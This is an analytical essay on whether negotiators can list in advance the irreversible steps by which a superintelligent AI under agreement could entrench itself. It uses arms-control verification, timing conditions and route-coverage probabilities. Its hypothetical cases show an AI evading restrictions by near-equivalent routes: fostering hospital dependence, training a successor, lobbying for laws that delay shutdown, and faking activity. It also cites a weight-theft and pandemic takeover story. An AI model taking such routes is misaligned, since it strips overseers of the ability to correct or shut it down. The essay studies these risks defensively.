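# Unforeseen irreversible routes in agreements with superintelligent AI

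## Agreements with a more capable AI and the points past which a breach cannot be undone

An agreement between humans and a superintelligence would specify what the AI may do, what it must never do, and how the humans may respond if it breaks the terms. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. No such agreement exists, and little has been published on how to write one. The nearest published work deals with agreements between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to limits on AI. Those agreements would regulate AI but would not include it as a party.

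Suppose that a group of governments engages a superintelligence to run medical research, hospital planning and freight for their populations. The AI works from three data centres, and the governments hold a switch that cuts the power to all of them. Before signing, their negotiators write down five steps that they take to be irreversible, and resolve to throw the switch if the AI takes any one of them:

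1. It takes command of an armed force.
2. It runs a copy of itself outside the three data centres.
3. It gains control of the switch.
4. It opens a factory that can make and repair machines, computers included, without human workers.
5. It takes over a country's electricity supply.

The negotiators fear entrenchment, meaning that the AI reaches a position from which humans can no longer remove or overrule it. Their list consists of listed thresholds, which are specific acts or states that the parties name in advance as breaches requiring a response. Such a list makes breaches easier to identify. An inspector can tell whether a factory employs anybody, and a government that sees tanks moving on the AI's orders does not need to debate what "breach" means.

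Suppose the AI keeps to all five terms. Over several years it gives such good advice that hospitals, courts and ministries stop training people to work without it, and the staff who remember the old procedures retire. No soldier has obeyed it and no copy has left the data centres. Humans still hold the switch and it still works, but using it would stop treatment for millions of patients, and no government will do that. The AI has become entrenched by an unlisted route, meaning one that crosses no listed threshold. The negotiators could add dependence to the list as a sixth item, because it is easy to describe. Routes that no human has described are harder to guard against, and an AI far better at searching than its human partners may well find some.

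The alternative to listing forbidden acts is a general standard, which defines a breach by something such as the resources the AI holds or the capability it has gained, whatever means it used. Under a rule that the AI may do nothing that leaves humans unable to replace it, gradually taking control of the hospitals would count as a breach even if nobody had thought of hospitals. The drawback is that somebody must judge when humans are becoming unable to replace the AI, early enough for the judgment to be useful.

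### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) distinguishes two dates that people planning around AI risk tend to treat as one. On the day of takeover, AI systems have firm political control, give humans orders and hold a monopoly on violence. The point of no return is the day when the people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which may come years before the takeover.

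In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to give such a system acceptable aims, other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to talk them out of it. Conquest might still be years away, but the outcome is already settled. In another, weak and specialised AI systems have spread through the economy, and the money they earn creates too much political opposition for anyone to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. He also imagines persuasion tools that wreck public reasoning while AI remains unimpressive at everything else, so that governments can no longer take the danger seriously. The economic example resembles the hospital case because in both, the humans keep all their formal powers but lose the ability to use them.

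This distinction shows that a threshold already on the negotiators' list is set too late. A factory that makes its own computers without human workers gives the AI somewhere to keep running after the three data centres are shut down, so the switch may be useless by the day the factory opens. That day is close to the day of takeover, and the negotiators need to move the threshold to an earlier one, such as the day construction starts.

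Critics of the essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, and so is not a fact about the world. If the governments can respond only with the switch, the point comes when the factory can house the AI. If they can also cut off the factory's metal and electricity, it comes later, perhaps when the factory has built up its own stocks. If they are prepared to bomb the building, it comes later still, though the factory is the same in all three cases. The critics also doubted that influence over real affairs is lost at any single moment that someone could identify, even afterwards.

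Kokotajlo partly allows for both points in his essay. His definition refers to a "we" whose influence is at stake, and he grants that the loss of control might take several years or might already be under way. But he treats gradual loss as a possibility, and anyone drafting an agreement would do better to treat it as the ordinary case.

Given this objection, a threshold must name the response it is meant to protect. Under a ban on factories without workers, inspectors know what to look for but not how long they have. A ban on starting any construction that would let the AI survive the loss of the three data centres defines the breach by its effect on the switch, so governments can estimate the date by which they must throw it. In the hospital case, they must estimate how long the harm from throwing the switch would remain acceptable to them, because a response that no government would choose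 does not delay the point of no return.

### Adequate verification

American officials faced a similar problem of timing in the 1970s, with a partner of roughly equal ability. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. Neither could see everything the other did, so Washington needed a standard for how much checking was enough. *Verification*, a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how that standard developed. President Nixon told his delegation to seek terms that were "adequately verifiable", and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met this standard if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk or affected the strategic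 balance "in time for the United States to respond effectively".

In testimony on the second SALT treaty, Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, said he thought this standard was safe because it put the Soviet Union in a "double bind." He argued that any cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter militarily and hardly worth the political risk. If the Soviets cheated enough to shift the military balance, the United States would detect it early enough to respond as needed.

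The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective". Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation at the start of the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), gave the word its best-known definition. He told senators at the INF Treaty hearings that the United States must be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes these words from a 1992 Senate report.

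Nitze had already given the reasoning behind them at the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, in an address now filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He admitted that inspectors could not guarantee that no missiles were hidden on Soviet territory. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews for them or maintain bases for them without being detected, and that a force without tests, crews and bases would have no military significance.

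The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) still gives the American standard for adequate verification as confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. By the same standard, verification of an agreement with an AI is adequate if it can reveal any breach that matters in time for an effective response.

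Some in Washington wanted more than this. Krass describes a "legalistic" school, which treated every violation as evidence of bad faith, and a "metaphysical" school, which reasoned that nobody had ever found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. He dismissed that reasoning as a tautology and argued that no system of checks can prove the absence of cheating. SIPRI's book concludes that verification can keep working only if the standard is to detect significant violations in time. The metaphysical school has a better case when the other party is a superintelligence, because successful hiding becomes much more likely. But its demand is still impossible to meet, and a government that insisted on it could not sign any agreement.

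Hafemeister records a more useful addition from 1992, when James Baker, as Secretary of State, also wanted verification to reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The hospital case consists almost entirely of such a pattern. One ministry that stops training its staff matters little, but the AI becomes entrenched as more ministries do the same.

Brown's double bind rested on the premise that both sides already held such huge arsenals that shifting the balance would take a huge effort, which would be hard to hide. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that two Ohio State University researchers wrote for a mock Senate hearing, estimated the chance of detection. A new weapon must pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, which takes at least ten years. If the United States had only an even chance of noticing each stage after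 research, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. The researchers thought the real odds of detection were much better than even.

A superintelligence might undercut both parts of that reasoning. It would not need a huge effort if a small step, such as one well-placed copy of itself, were enough. And multiplying the four chances is valid only if the checks fail independently. A partner that understood how the inspectors worked could use that knowledge to defeat all four. This is an inference from the arms control argument's assumptions, which were not made with such a partner in mind.

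Even an agreement between equals can leave open a route that one side did not foresee. American negotiators believed that the 1972 SALT I agreement stopped the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) reports that Soviet engineers then fitted the much larger SS-19 missile into a slightly enlarged SS-11 silo, which the United States had not expected them to be able to do. The United States lost an advantage but could still respond, so it could raise the matter in the next round of talks, whereas humans would have no next round with an entrenched AI.

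### The timing condition

The official definitions all compare lengths of time. Let D be the time from the start of a breach until humans detect it, R the time from detection until their response takes hold, and N the time from the start of the breach until the point of no return for that response. Verification is adequate only if

D + R < N.

In 1979 Brown could argue that the United States had time to spare. It had just lost two listening posts in Iran, and he expected it to need about a year to regain the ability to verify the new treaty adequately. In April, the New York Times reported that he did not think the gap was decisive, partly because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty.

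Detection can take longer than anyone plans for. Hafemeister recounts that the Soviet Union had transferred 72 missiles of a type banned by the INF Treaty to three allies in Eastern Europe, and that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers. The United States learned of the missiles only in early 1990, more than two years after the signing, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own.

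R depends on politics as much as on machinery. The Senate committee warned in 1979 that the ability to detect a violation would matter little without the will to act on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials raised concerns about a new Russian missile in meetings from 2013 onwards, and Russia denied any violation. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes. By late 2018, when American intelligence officials were still publishing details of the violation, Russia had deployed several battalions with the missile.

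In the factory example, suppose the negotiators move the threshold back to the first day of construction and name the switch as the response. Inspectors visit each site every 30 days, so work that begins just after a visit can go unseen for 30 days. Analysts need another 5 days to confirm the inspectors' findings, so D is 35 days. Governments need 20 days to agree and 10 to shut the data centres down safely, so R is 30 days. Together, D and R total 65 days, which leaves 135 days to spare if the factory could house the AI after 200 days.

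Imperfect inspectors reduce that margin. If they have an even chance of recognising the building at each visit, governments might allow for four visits, which raises D to 125 days and the total to 155. That is still within the limit, with a 1 in 16 chance that inspectors miss the building on all four visits, again assuming that the visits fail independently. But if the AI knows how to finish the factory in 60 days, the total of 65 days is too long even with perfect inspectors. Weekly visits would fix this by cutting the total to 42 days (7 + 5 + 30).

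Humans can measure D and R reasonably well for a threshold they have listed, because both describe their own institutions. N depends on how fast the AI can build, and they would have to estimate that speed for a builder better than any they have known. In the hospital case, nobody has arranged to check whether nurses can still work without the AI, so D has no upper limit, and a faster response cannot make up for that.

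Can any list written in advance satisfy the timing condition, when the AI may know irreversible routes that the list's writers do not? If not, is there a general standard humans could apply that would warn them before N runs out?

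## The case that no advance list of thresholds can be complete

An advance list fails the timing condition as soon as the AI takes a route that the list's writers left out, because nobody is checking for it. People who think every such list is incomplete argue that there are more ways to become entrenched than humans can write down. They add that an AI looking for effective plans will replace listed steps with unlisted ones that achieve the same result, and that it needs only one of these.

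### Cognitive uncontainability and rich domains

Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence and the author of most of the AI alignment material on the reference site Arbital. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if humans cannot foresee all the strategies open to it, usually because the agent is smarter than they are. Anybody who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could play at least as well by making those moves. A less capable agent can also be uncontainable if it searches a part of the domain that humans handle badly.

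Under strong uncontainability, the agent uses facts that humans do not know to form plans that humans would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. People in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might have understood a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but they could not have told from a sketch that an air conditioner would work, because they did not know the facts that explain why it does.

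In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes two arguments for expecting this of a superintelligence. One is that some fields, above all human psychology, are complicated and only partly mapped, and the weaknesses already found there have often surprised people. The other generalizes from history. People in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, although both were the same species, and there is no special reason to think that the present generation is the first to know all the laws that matter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *Resources for Chapter 6*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling it "a dicey affair" to try to counter or contain a superintelligence.

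How much a smarter agent can surprise people depends on the domain. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for a person to work through every possible game, and anyone who has done so never has to lose, however clever the opponent. A rich domain is too large and too poorly understood for humans to search fully or to bound, which means showing from its known rules that some result cannot happen in it.

Very few real settings are as closed as a game on paper. In Arbital's example, a tic-tac-toe program running on a real computer makes some transistors act as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The example is far-fetched, but it illustrates that the rules of a game limit only the moves inside the game. The AI in the running example needs no such tricks to reach a rich domain, because the governments have engaged it to work on hospitals and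 freight.

### Three grades of unanticipated route

Arbital describes the winning options of a strongly uncontainable agent as ones "that we didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand". A route can be one we didn't imagine even if we could have invented it and would understand it.

An overlooked route is one in a field that humans know well, which the negotiators would have listed if they had thought of it. Suppose the governments ask the AI for advice on patient safety, and it recommends a law under which a court must approve any interruption to hospital computing, and appeals take two years. The negotiators were thinking about soldiers and factories, so they missed this route, though any lawyer could have told them that such a law disables the switch.

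In a long route, humans could understand each step but could not have found the combination. The AI might arrange several thousand freight contracts so that each is the cheapest on offer, but together they leave every region's food and medicine dependent on schedules that only the AI can compute. An auditor who had the whole pattern explained to them would agree that it works, but no team of auditors could have picked it out beforehand from all the other ways of arranging the contracts.

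An opaque route works through causes that humans do not understand. For example, a certain pattern of wording in medical advice might make readers trust its source more, through a feature of the brain that no psychologist has discovered. The negotiators could read every message the AI sends and see nothing wrong.

A single overlooked route is enough to make a list of thresholds incomplete, and the hospital route in the running example is one. The argument therefore does not depend on opaque or long routes, although opaque ones attract the most attention and disbelief. Believing that physics is nearly finished, or finding the idea of hypnotic wording absurd, does not refute the argument.

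Overlooked routes show that the lists people actually write will have gaps. People often draw the slightly stronger conclusion that a complete list is impossible, but humans could in principle have listed each of these routes. The difference matters little to negotiators, because they can't tell a complete list from one that omits something none of them has thought of.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

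Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives a reason to expect an AI to come across the gaps in a list, so a list with gaps may not be good enough. Suppose an AI would choose plan X, and its programmers add a penalty that excludes X. The next-best plan may then be X′, the plan most like X that escapes the penalty.

Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. With more computing power, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers put a penalty of 100 units on that, so it moves on to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. Once they have banned every psychoactive drug it might force on people, it plans to have a separate machine administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign. After a ban on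 persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

The programmers in this story are not careless. Each penalty works against the plans that the AI can think of at the time, and fails when the AI becomes able to think of more. Arbital gives three preconditions for the pattern:

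1. The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a plan similar to the blocked one can meet the same criterion.
2. The search covers a rich domain, so humans cannot be certain that they have described all the relevant neighbours of the blocked plan.
3. The AI has no exact specification of what humans value in that domain.

Chess shows why the third matters. The game is too complicated for human players to identify the winning moves with certainty, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of good play. Human values have no such exact definition. Arbital compares them to the word "poisonous", which people understand as a single idea even though it covers a very irregular set of molecules. "Entrenched" is probably similar. The negotiators know roughly what they mean by it, but no simple description covers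 all the arrangements of laws, machines and habits that would bring it about.

All three preconditions may well hold in the running example. Unlike a penalty in its programming, the list does not change what the AI wants, but the threat of being switched off has much the same effect. An AI that wants to keep running has a reason to avoid the five listed steps but not their close equivalents. The negotiators forbade a factory that can make and repair machines without human workers, so the AI opens one that employs a single caretaker. They forbade it to run a copy of itself outside the data centres, so it trains a new system that is not a copy but pursues the same aims. They forbade it to take over a country's electricity supply, so it buys the gas that the power stations run on.

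The negotiators could amend the list after each of these discoveries, as the programmers did, but only if they notice the new step while they can still act on it. This process ends the first time an unlisted step is also irreversible, because amending the list can't undo that step.

Arbital offers some support from human behaviour. When a law forbids a profitable practice, people who expect no penalty for obeying its letter while defeating its purpose usually switch to a similar practice that is barely legal. Arbital also says that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. Cases of search algorithms doing the same would be stronger evidence, and Yampolskiy cites two surveys of programs that acted in ways their makers had not anticipated.

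Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the article that he accepted most of the reasoning but doubted that it described any system worth worrying about. He read it as showing that building an AI to pursue an explicit, directly defined goal is hopeless. He thought it unlikely that anybody would build a system to maximise one quantity subject to improvised penalties, since that "looks totally doomed" from the start, and he expected reasonable developers to be working on other designs. He was not sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything.

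Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano might disagree about whether the advanced systems that matter will choose actions by their consequences, or maximise anything over a rich space. He expected Christiano to say they won't and to cite approval agents, which take whatever action their human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would do it too once somebody worked out the design in detail, because they would be searching a rich space for the action with the highest score. He also offered to amend the article to say clearly that the problem comes from consequentialism or bounded maximising in such a space, when humans cannot state their values precisely.

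The exchange ended there. Christiano's reply concerns what sensible developers will build, so it bears on only part of the argument about agreements. If they build a system that doesn't tend to look for ways around restrictions, the list will rarely be tested. But his reply gives negotiators no reason to trust the list if the system they face does look for ways around it. They may also be unable to tell which kind of system they are dealing with, particularly if someone else built it.

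Entrenchment does not have to be the AI's goal either. Suppose its only goal is to treat patients at the lowest cost, and the most efficient plan is to close the courses that train staff to work without it. If the negotiators forbid that, the AI keeps the courses open but fills the timetable with other subjects. This is the nearest unblocked way to save money, and it still makes the hospitals dependent on the AI.

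### Why high coverage gives little protection

A list of thresholds that covers nearly every irreversible route would remove nearly all of the danger from accidents, but not necessarily from a capable AI that can search for the routes the list misses.

Suppose that 200 routes to entrenchment would work, and that the negotiators have listed 190 of them, or 95%. If the AI has an independent 30% chance of discovering each of the remaining ten, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. It therefore has about a 97% chance of finding at least one unlisted route.

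If an accident that leads to entrenchment is equally likely to follow any of the 200 routes, the list covers it 95% of the time. But the list does almost nothing against an AI searching for a route, because it only lowers the AI's chance of finding one from near certainty to 97%.

With m unlisted routes and a chance p of finding each, the general formula is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

The AI's chance of finding an uncovered route depends on how many routes are left over, not on the percentage covered. If there were 2,000 routes, covering 95% of them would leave 100, and the AI would almost certainly find one. If there were only 20, the same coverage would leave one, and the AI would have a 30% chance of finding it. The negotiators cannot tell which case they are in, because they would have to count the routes they have not thought of.

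These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the AI is willing to take an unlisted route once it finds one and nobody notices in time by other means. The calculation also assumes that the routes humans left out are no harder to find than the rest. That may be wrong, because a route that negotiators missed could be hard for anyone to find, including the AI.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If all ten routes depend on one insight, such as a way to influence legislatures, an AI finds either all ten or none, and the probability that it finds at least one drops from 97% to 30%. The table gives some other cases.

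| Assumptions | Unlisted routes | Chance that the AI finds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% coverage, 30% chance for each route, independent | 10 | 97% |
| 99% coverage, otherwise the same | 2 | 51% |
| 99.5% coverage, otherwise the same | 1 | 30% |
| 95% coverage, unlisted routes harder to find (5% each) | 10 | 40% |
| 95% coverage, two separate insights that open five routes each (30% per insight) | 10 | 51% |
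| 95% coverage, one shared insight (30%) | 10 | 30% |
| 95% coverage, even odds that the AI is a strong searcher (60% for each route) or finds nothing | 10 | 50% |

Correlation helps the negotiators considerably, and the table leaves out part of the benefit. If all ten omissions come from one blind spot, a single new entry, such as a ban on any law that delays a shutdown, may close them all. But even in the most favourable rows, the AI has a 30% chance of finding an omission, six times the figure for an accident. The risk from ten independent routes would fall to 5% only if the AI's chance of finding each one were about half of one per cent. That is a lot to assume about a system that searches better than any human. The chance also rises with time, since an agreement meant to last for decades gives the AI decades to look.

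### What the impossibility proofs establish

Some computer scientists claim to have proved that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. Their proofs establish a narrower result than newspaper readers might assume. The broader claim would make the negotiators' calculation pointless, so the proofs are worth following closely.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known argument. It relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure called Harm could determine, for any program and any state of the world, whether running the program would harm humans. For any program T, we could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something that harms humans.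 The new program reaches the harmful action only if T stops. We could therefore use Harm to determine whether T stops, for every T. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

To extend this from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any program's input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) classes this result as a corollary of Rice's theorem (1953). Under that theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do.

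*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that engineers need to judge only the program in front of them, not arbitrary programs. Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. The response also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since developers could design one that does not, and a system that did so for no reason would hardly seem intelligent. It grants that complex AI may still be unpredictable in practice and treats this as a serious source of risk.

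Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They note that people cope with other problems of the same type by accepting approximate answers, whose error rate can be as small as one likes but never zero. They also mention formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, which works for restricted kinds of software such as train scheduling. Unlike the Cambridge group, they doubt that anybody could restrict a superintelligence so tightly and still get its help with epidemics or climate change. That doubt is a judgment about engineering and usefulness, which computability theory cannot settle.

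Later work has shifted the dispute to how an AI is built. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they argue that developers can assemble provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and should also require that the AI always halts. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such restrictions do not extend to a system that changes itself. He concedes that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though the check may take impractically long. But he claims that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property that holds today will still hold after the system next modifies itself.

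This preprint matters more to an agreement than the earlier proofs do, because a superintelligence may be a different system five years after signing, and a certificate issued at signing would not automatically apply to its successor. Gumbau Mezquita also claims that for any limited scheme of checks that does not reject correct evidence, there is some sequence of changes that the scheme will approve at every stage while the AI keeps violating the safety property. A list of thresholds with regular inspections is arguably such a scheme. But even if such a sequence exists, the AI in the three data centres may not be able to follow it, and it may not lead to entrenchment.

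None of these proofs shows that a particular list fails, because they are about predicting what a program will do, and a list of thresholds does not depend on such predictions. An inspector can count the workers in a factory without analysing the AI's code. If a program can only light one of nine lamps, a list with nine entries covers everything it can do, even if the program is impossible to analyse. Conversely, a program that somebody has analysed completely can still defeat a list that leaves out hospitals, if nobody thinks to ask what the program will do to them. Whether a list has gaps depends on facts about factories, laws and people, which the argument from rich domains addresses and the argument from computability does not.

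The proofs are relevant, however, to one way of filling the gaps, which is to have a program check each of the AI's plans before allowing it. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, explained that an observer might not know whether the containment program was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. In terms of the timing condition, such a program puts no limit on the time to detection. The governments could set a limit by rejecting every plan the program fails to clear within a week, but they would also reject some harmless plans.

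Yampolskiy's argument is about intelligence, not computation. He sets out to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

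At most this proves that some of the decisions will escape prediction. A weak chess player can foresee many of a champion's moves, such as an obvious recapture, and still lose. The proof does not show that the decisions leading to entrenchment are among the unpredictable ones. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that outcomes are often easier to predict than the steps towards them. For example, Deep Blue's developers did not know its next move, but they knew it would try to win. Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

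Writing a list of thresholds requires even less knowledge than predicting outcomes. The list works if every route to entrenchment crosses some listed threshold early enough. A novice playing a grandmaster cannot predict the moves but knows that checkmate always involves an attack on the king. "The king is under attack" is therefore a complete one-item list of thresholds for checkmate. It is of little use as a warning, though, because the first attack on the king may be the checkmate itself. The negotiators need a threshold that every route must cross and that leaves them time to detect the crossing and respond. Neither Yampolskiy's proof nor the proofs from computability rule out such a threshold.

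## The case that lists can be made good enough

Negotiators have several answers to the objection that their list is incomplete. The laws of nature rule out some routes, even for a superintelligent AI. Many of the remaining routes may pass through a few common stages, which are easier to list than the routes themselves. The parties can amend the list as they learn more, and can require the AI to report routes it discovers. They can also list what the AI may do instead, and forbid everything else.

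### Limits set by physics

No mixture of chemical reagents will turn lead into gold. Reagents rearrange the electrons around atoms but don't change the nuclei, and an atom is lead because of the number of protons in its nucleus. Chemists have tested these rules precisely and understand the underlying physics, so they can expect even a superintelligence with a chemistry set to fail. The negotiators can leave this route off their list without knowing anything about the AI's plans.

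The Fermi paradox provides weaker evidence against some discoveries in unknown physics. It is the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations in such a large, old universe. If physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, a distant civilisation could have reached Earth more easily, and its absence would be harder to explain. That counts slightly against such physics. But there may be no other civilisations, and the paradox has no bearing on discoveries that would be useful on Earth and invisible from other stars.

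Physical limits can also help negotiators write thresholds that cover methods they have not imagined. A copy of the AI must run on computers that draw electricity, no matter how it gets out of the three data centres. Governments could demand an explanation for every site that draws more than a set amount, without guessing how a copy might get there.

The amount is hard to choose. Suppose the AI needs 20 megawatts today, and inspectors account for every site above 1 megawatt. If the AI learns to run on a twenty-fifth of the power, a copy needs only 0.8 megawatts and escapes notice. Physics sets a minimum for the energy computing requires, but it is far below what present machines use.

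A limit also holds only within its own domain. Nuclear reactions can change one element into another, so the rule about lead and gold does not cover what a particle accelerator could do.

These limits help negotiators least with routes that depend on human behavior and politics, where they need the most help. Psychologists have no equivalent of the periodic table for how people come to trust an adviser, and no law of politics determines which bills a parliament will pass. A formal rule, such as requiring a two-thirds vote to change the shutdown law, limits how the law can change but not the reasons members vote as they do. The hospital route requires only retirements and budgets that each look sensible, without any new science.

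### Stages that many routes share

A better argument for lists comes from critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, who say that intelligence alone does not give an AI power. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, discusses the book's story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also an opportunity to stop it. Better security at the AI company might prevent the theft, and better security at the laboratories might prevent the pandemic. Cheap, fast language models could also continuously check the AI's memories and emails for signs of malice.

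Experiments also take time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would rely on simulations, learn all it could from existing data and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but doubts that it would make inventions such as microscopic self-copying factories easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Each experiment the AI cannot avoid adds to N, the time humans have before the point of no return.

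Many routes may pass through the same stage because they require materials and cooperation. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* assumes that a large population of AIs wants to overthrow humanity, and examines how they might succeed. In many of the essay's scenarios, the AIs first need a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers and factories safe from shutdown. They might persuade or threaten people into renting it for them, or make a deal with a government. They might also fake their activity on a company's servers so that the company believes they are working for it.

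If every route to entrenchment needed such a base, the negotiators could list only that stage. A threshold there would cover all 200 routes in the earlier calculation and any that nobody had counted.

But this works only if every route needs the base. Suppose 20 of the 200 routes do not need it. If the AI has the same independent 30% chance of finding each of those 20, it has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one.

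Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly conclude in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that agency, resources, authority and coordination can contribute to risk alongside intelligence, but are not necessary for every pathway. People may carry out the advice of a system that has no tools of its own, and one consequential action may set off failures that spread without further help.

An AI may also find cooperation easier to obtain than the critics expect. Cold Takes estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends on assumptions about the computing power needed to train and run such systems, but if it is roughly right, an AI could supply much of its own workforce.

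The hospital case shows how hard it is to define a shared stage. The AI stays in the three data centres where the governments put it, but those data centres could count as its base because no government will cut their power. If the negotiators define a base as property outside the data centres, inspectors know what to look for but miss the hospital route. If they define it as any arrangement that makes shutdown unacceptable, they cover the hospitals, but somebody must judge when the AI has breached such a general standard.

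Shared stages are still worth listing if the routes that avoid them are slow. In the running example, the AI could house itself in a factory after 200 days, whereas the hospitals take several years to become dependent. The negotiators could list thresholds for the fast routes and look for slow ones in a yearly review. This would work only if no fast route avoids the listed stages and the reviewers recognise any slow route in time to add it to the list.

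### Amending the list and requiring disclosure

Negotiators can amend a list after it is agreed, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can with its schedules of toxic chemicals, but this works only while the newly discovered step is still reversible. A duty to disclose could give the negotiators earlier warning, because the AI would have to report any route to entrenchment it found, even one it had no plan to use.

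Economists have studied whether a better-informed party would do this voluntarily. Their models distinguish uncertainty from unawareness. A homeowner who thinks a flood is unlikely is uncertain about floods, but if she has never thought of tsunamis, she is unaware of them and assigns them no probability.

Filiz-Ozbay (2011), in *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, models an insurer who knows every risk and a buyer who knows only some. The buyer becomes aware of a new risk if the contract mentions it. In one example, she owns something worth 1,000 that has a 99% chance of suffering damage of 100 and a 1% chance of suffering damage of 900. She has never thought of the larger damage, so she believes a loss of 100 is certain and will pay 100 to insure against it. The insurer expects to pay out 99 and so to make a profit of 1. If the larger damage occurs, the buyer receives nothing.

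The insurer could mention the larger damage and sell more cover, but the buyer would then have to decide how likely it was. If she thought it almost certain, she would pay about 896, and the insurer would make an enormous profit. But if she believed that, she should wonder why he mentioned it, because by her own reckoning he would have earned more by keeping quiet. Filiz-Ozbay rules out outcomes in which the buyer's beliefs conflict with the insurer's decision to speak in this way. Filiz-Ozbay proves that there is always an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side gains by changing, in which the insurer tells the buyer nothing new. In some cases, no equilibrium with a complete contract remains once the conflicting outcomes are ruled out.

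Unlike the buyer in that model, human negotiators would suspect that something is missing. They are more like the parties in Tirole's *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2008), who are "unaware, but aware that they are unaware". In that paper, a buyer and a seller agree on a standard design that may turn out to be wrong for the buyer, and either can put effort into finding a better one before signing. Tirole calls describing the better design an "eye-opener" because the description alone reveals that the standard one is wrong, so the party who found it cannot charge for the idea.

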